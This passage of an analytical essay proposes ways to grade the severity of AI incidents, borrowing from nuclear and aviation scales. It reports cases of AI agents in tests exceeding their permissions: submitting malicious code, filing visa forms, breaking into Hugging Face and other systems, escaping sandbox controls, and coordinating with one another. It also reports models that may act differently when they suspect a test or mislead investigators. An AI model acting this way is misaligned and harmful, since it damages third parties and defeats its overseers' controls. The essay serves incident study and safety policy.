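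The State Department's checks on the visa forms were all in place, which suggests Level 0. The table adds a level for poor procedures because the filing in May apparently went unnoticed and 19 more followed. But a model that submits the wrong form to one live site could do the same on any other. For example, a false police tip could send officers to an innocent person's door. That would score 21 even with "limited" barriers, such as detectives checking the story.

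### Failure rates that depend on the search

Nuclear analysts can look up how often a diesel generator fails to start, but nobody has comparable figures for AI agents. The available rates depend heavily on which records investigators searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The table compares the searches it reports with AISI's test.

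| Search | Cases found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs with Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 1 in 5 |
| AISI's runs with the other six models | 1 of 79 | 1 in 79 |
| Anthropic's first scan of cybersecurity tests | 3 of about 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest scan | 4 of about 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

These rates measure different things. AISI counted any run with an unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, while Anthropic counted break-ins. Anthropic's widest scan also included many transcripts with no sign of internet access, and its first scan missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

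The failure rate also depends on the software around the model, so a single figure is hard to give. In a test it built after the breach, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT.

Broad bands are the best reply to this objection, because an ERC rater can decide whether several good barriers remained, or one, or none, without knowing whether maintainers catch 90% or 99% of malicious code. The drawback is that two events in the same band may differ tenfold in how close they came to an accident, as they can on INES.

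### Disagreement about the worst outcome

Raters might disagree about whether the worst credible outcome at Hugging Face was a larger data theft, tampering with models that thousands of companies use, or agents that their developer could no longer stop. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. Records of past crashes help settle such disagreements in aviation, but there is no record of completed AI catastrophes.

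A cap on the rating of events that caused no harm limits how much this disagreement can affect their scores. With a cap, a rater can't grade a refused piece of code as a catastrophe, however severe the consequences they imagine. The cap would not help with the Hugging Face incident, where the agents did cause harm.

Another possible remedy is to follow the European aviation scheme, which bases severity largely on the size of the aircraft. An AI scale could use the number of organisations that rely on the affected system and the permissions the agent had obtained. Investigators can establish both within days, but they would still have to decide how many of those organisations an attack could plausibly have reached.

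A list of reportable event types could include "an agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system", which would cover the Hugging Face incident regardless of what might have happened next. But a list written in early 2026 would probably have omitted visa forms, and perhaps the pressure on the maintainer.

### Barriers that fail together

Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000. If a single mistake in setting up the test removes all three, and testers make that mistake one time in 100, the chance of that rises to about one in 90.

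The four incidents that Anthropic assessed are close to this case. All four took place in tests built by the same outside partner, which told the models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had in fact connected them. The usual safeguards were also off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. That is partly right, but the models still chose to use the access the misconfiguration gave them, and Anthropic found recurring faults in their reasoning, including recklessness in pursuit of a task.

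At OpenAI, several protections depended on the same shared service. After an outage on 4 July, staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known route, but within days the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and one another. Agents also passed on what they learned, so a barrier that one agent had beaten was weaker against the rest. A crane's brakes don't weaken in this way. ERC is poorly suited to such interactions, as ICAO's review warned.

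A rater can partly correct for this by counting barriers with a common weakness as one or, as INES does, by adding a level for a common cause. In the AISI case, the two remaining protections were the maintainer's code review and the network monitoring by AISI's security staff. Because different organisations ran them, they were probably more independent than two controls inside one sandbox. But AISI's alert came after the agent had submitted the code, so it might have come too late to protect anyone who installed it.

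### A model that suspects a test

All three incidents began in tests, and a model may act differently when it thinks the situation isn't real. AISI's early analysis was mixed, and AISI could not be certain when its agent understood that it was affecting the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional.

This uncertainty can make a grade too high or too low. A model that attacks a real project because it thinks it is part of a game might behave well in ordinary use, while a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them might do worse outside them. In the four incidents with the misconfigured tests, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that can convince itself that a live system is a simulation is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack a live system.

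Asking the model may not help much. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, have an incentive to mislead both testers and investigators. They add that scientists lack reliable methods for minimising the problem.

The rating should be based on what the agent did to real systems, regardless of what it may have believed, because the maintainer received the same malicious code either way. It should also record the setting and which safeguards were off, so that nobody reads a grade from a permissive test as a forecast for ordinary users.

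The agent's own restraint also deserves little credit as a barrier. Some of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join in, and one that had hesitated went ahead after another agent told it to. If each of 1,000 agents has a 99% chance of refusing, about ten will go ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all 1,000 refuse is about 0.004%.

### One flaw in every copy

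An airline that finds a maintenance error in one aircraft can inspect the others and may find them sound. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so a tendency found in one copy is probably present in all of them. ERC would give the 20 visa applications 2 points each, or 40 in total, without accounting for what the same model might do with other forms.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 raised a similar problem, because the larger danger was at other plants. CVSS avoids this problem by scoring the flaw itself.

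A released model can have the same flaw as the test version but be less likely to break in on any given task, because released models usually run with safeguards that OpenAI and AISI had switched off. But if the released model does 1,000 times as many tasks and its safeguards make a break-in 100 times less likely per task, it will still cause ten times as many break-ins. Developers also can't see what happens to models whose weights anyone can download. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole chain of companies that deploy a model.

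Grading the event and the flaw separately would be sensible. The event grade would measure how close a particular agent came to causing harm. The flaw would get a broad band based on how widely people use the model and whether their copies have the safeguards that were missing in the event. The visa form incident would stay near the bottom of the event scale but could still prompt an urgent check of every model that fills in forms.

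### False alarms and hidden warnings

The argument against grading potential severity is that the grade depends on what the grader imagines could happen. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the AISI result "entirely unsurprising", since the testers had left the internet open and turned the filters off. The malicious code's score of 101 therefore partly reflects AISI's choices. AISI asked readers to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance", noting that it saw a few events under very specific conditions and that the public can't buy the models in that configuration.

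The number of warnings is also a worry. The first stage of Anthropic's widest scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. In the second stage, Claude reviewed them and found the four known incidents but nothing else similar or worse. If even a small share of the flagged transcripts had received a frightening grade, officials would soon have stopped reading the reports. The public might also discount the next warning, as some website owners may have done after the first PHP flaws.

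A high grade can make a developer's AI look more capable. The full headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that those incidents "prove just how capable AI is at hacking". A company that wants to impress investors therefore has less reason to argue for a lower grade than an airline has after a near-collision.

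The case against grading incidents by actual harm rests mostly on the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, so a harm-based grade would have been zero. When the shared service failed in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand what the agents had been doing. The evaluations resumed, and the agents had broken into Hugging Face within a week.

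A grade for weakened defences could have made those signs harder to overlook. The agents had already tried to get past a barrier and succeeded, which under the INES logic is a real initiator with at least one defence gone. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but nobody has published how many similar signals were not followed by an incident. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, and the next one may look different.

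The visa case followed the same course on a smaller scale, with one harmless filing in May and 19 more in August. A harm-based scale would also have rated the AISI incident zero, because one person's judgement stopped the attack. If the decision to investigate had depended on that rating, AISI might have continued to leave internet access on by default, and the next maintainer might have been less careful.

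Separate grades for actual and potential harm would address much of both complaints. The malicious code could be labelled "no harm found, one main barrier left", which is close to how AISI described it in prose. A regulator could then investigate it without telling the public that anything terrible had happened. Newspapers would probably quote the higher grade, so the grade for actual harm should come first and the two should never be added together.
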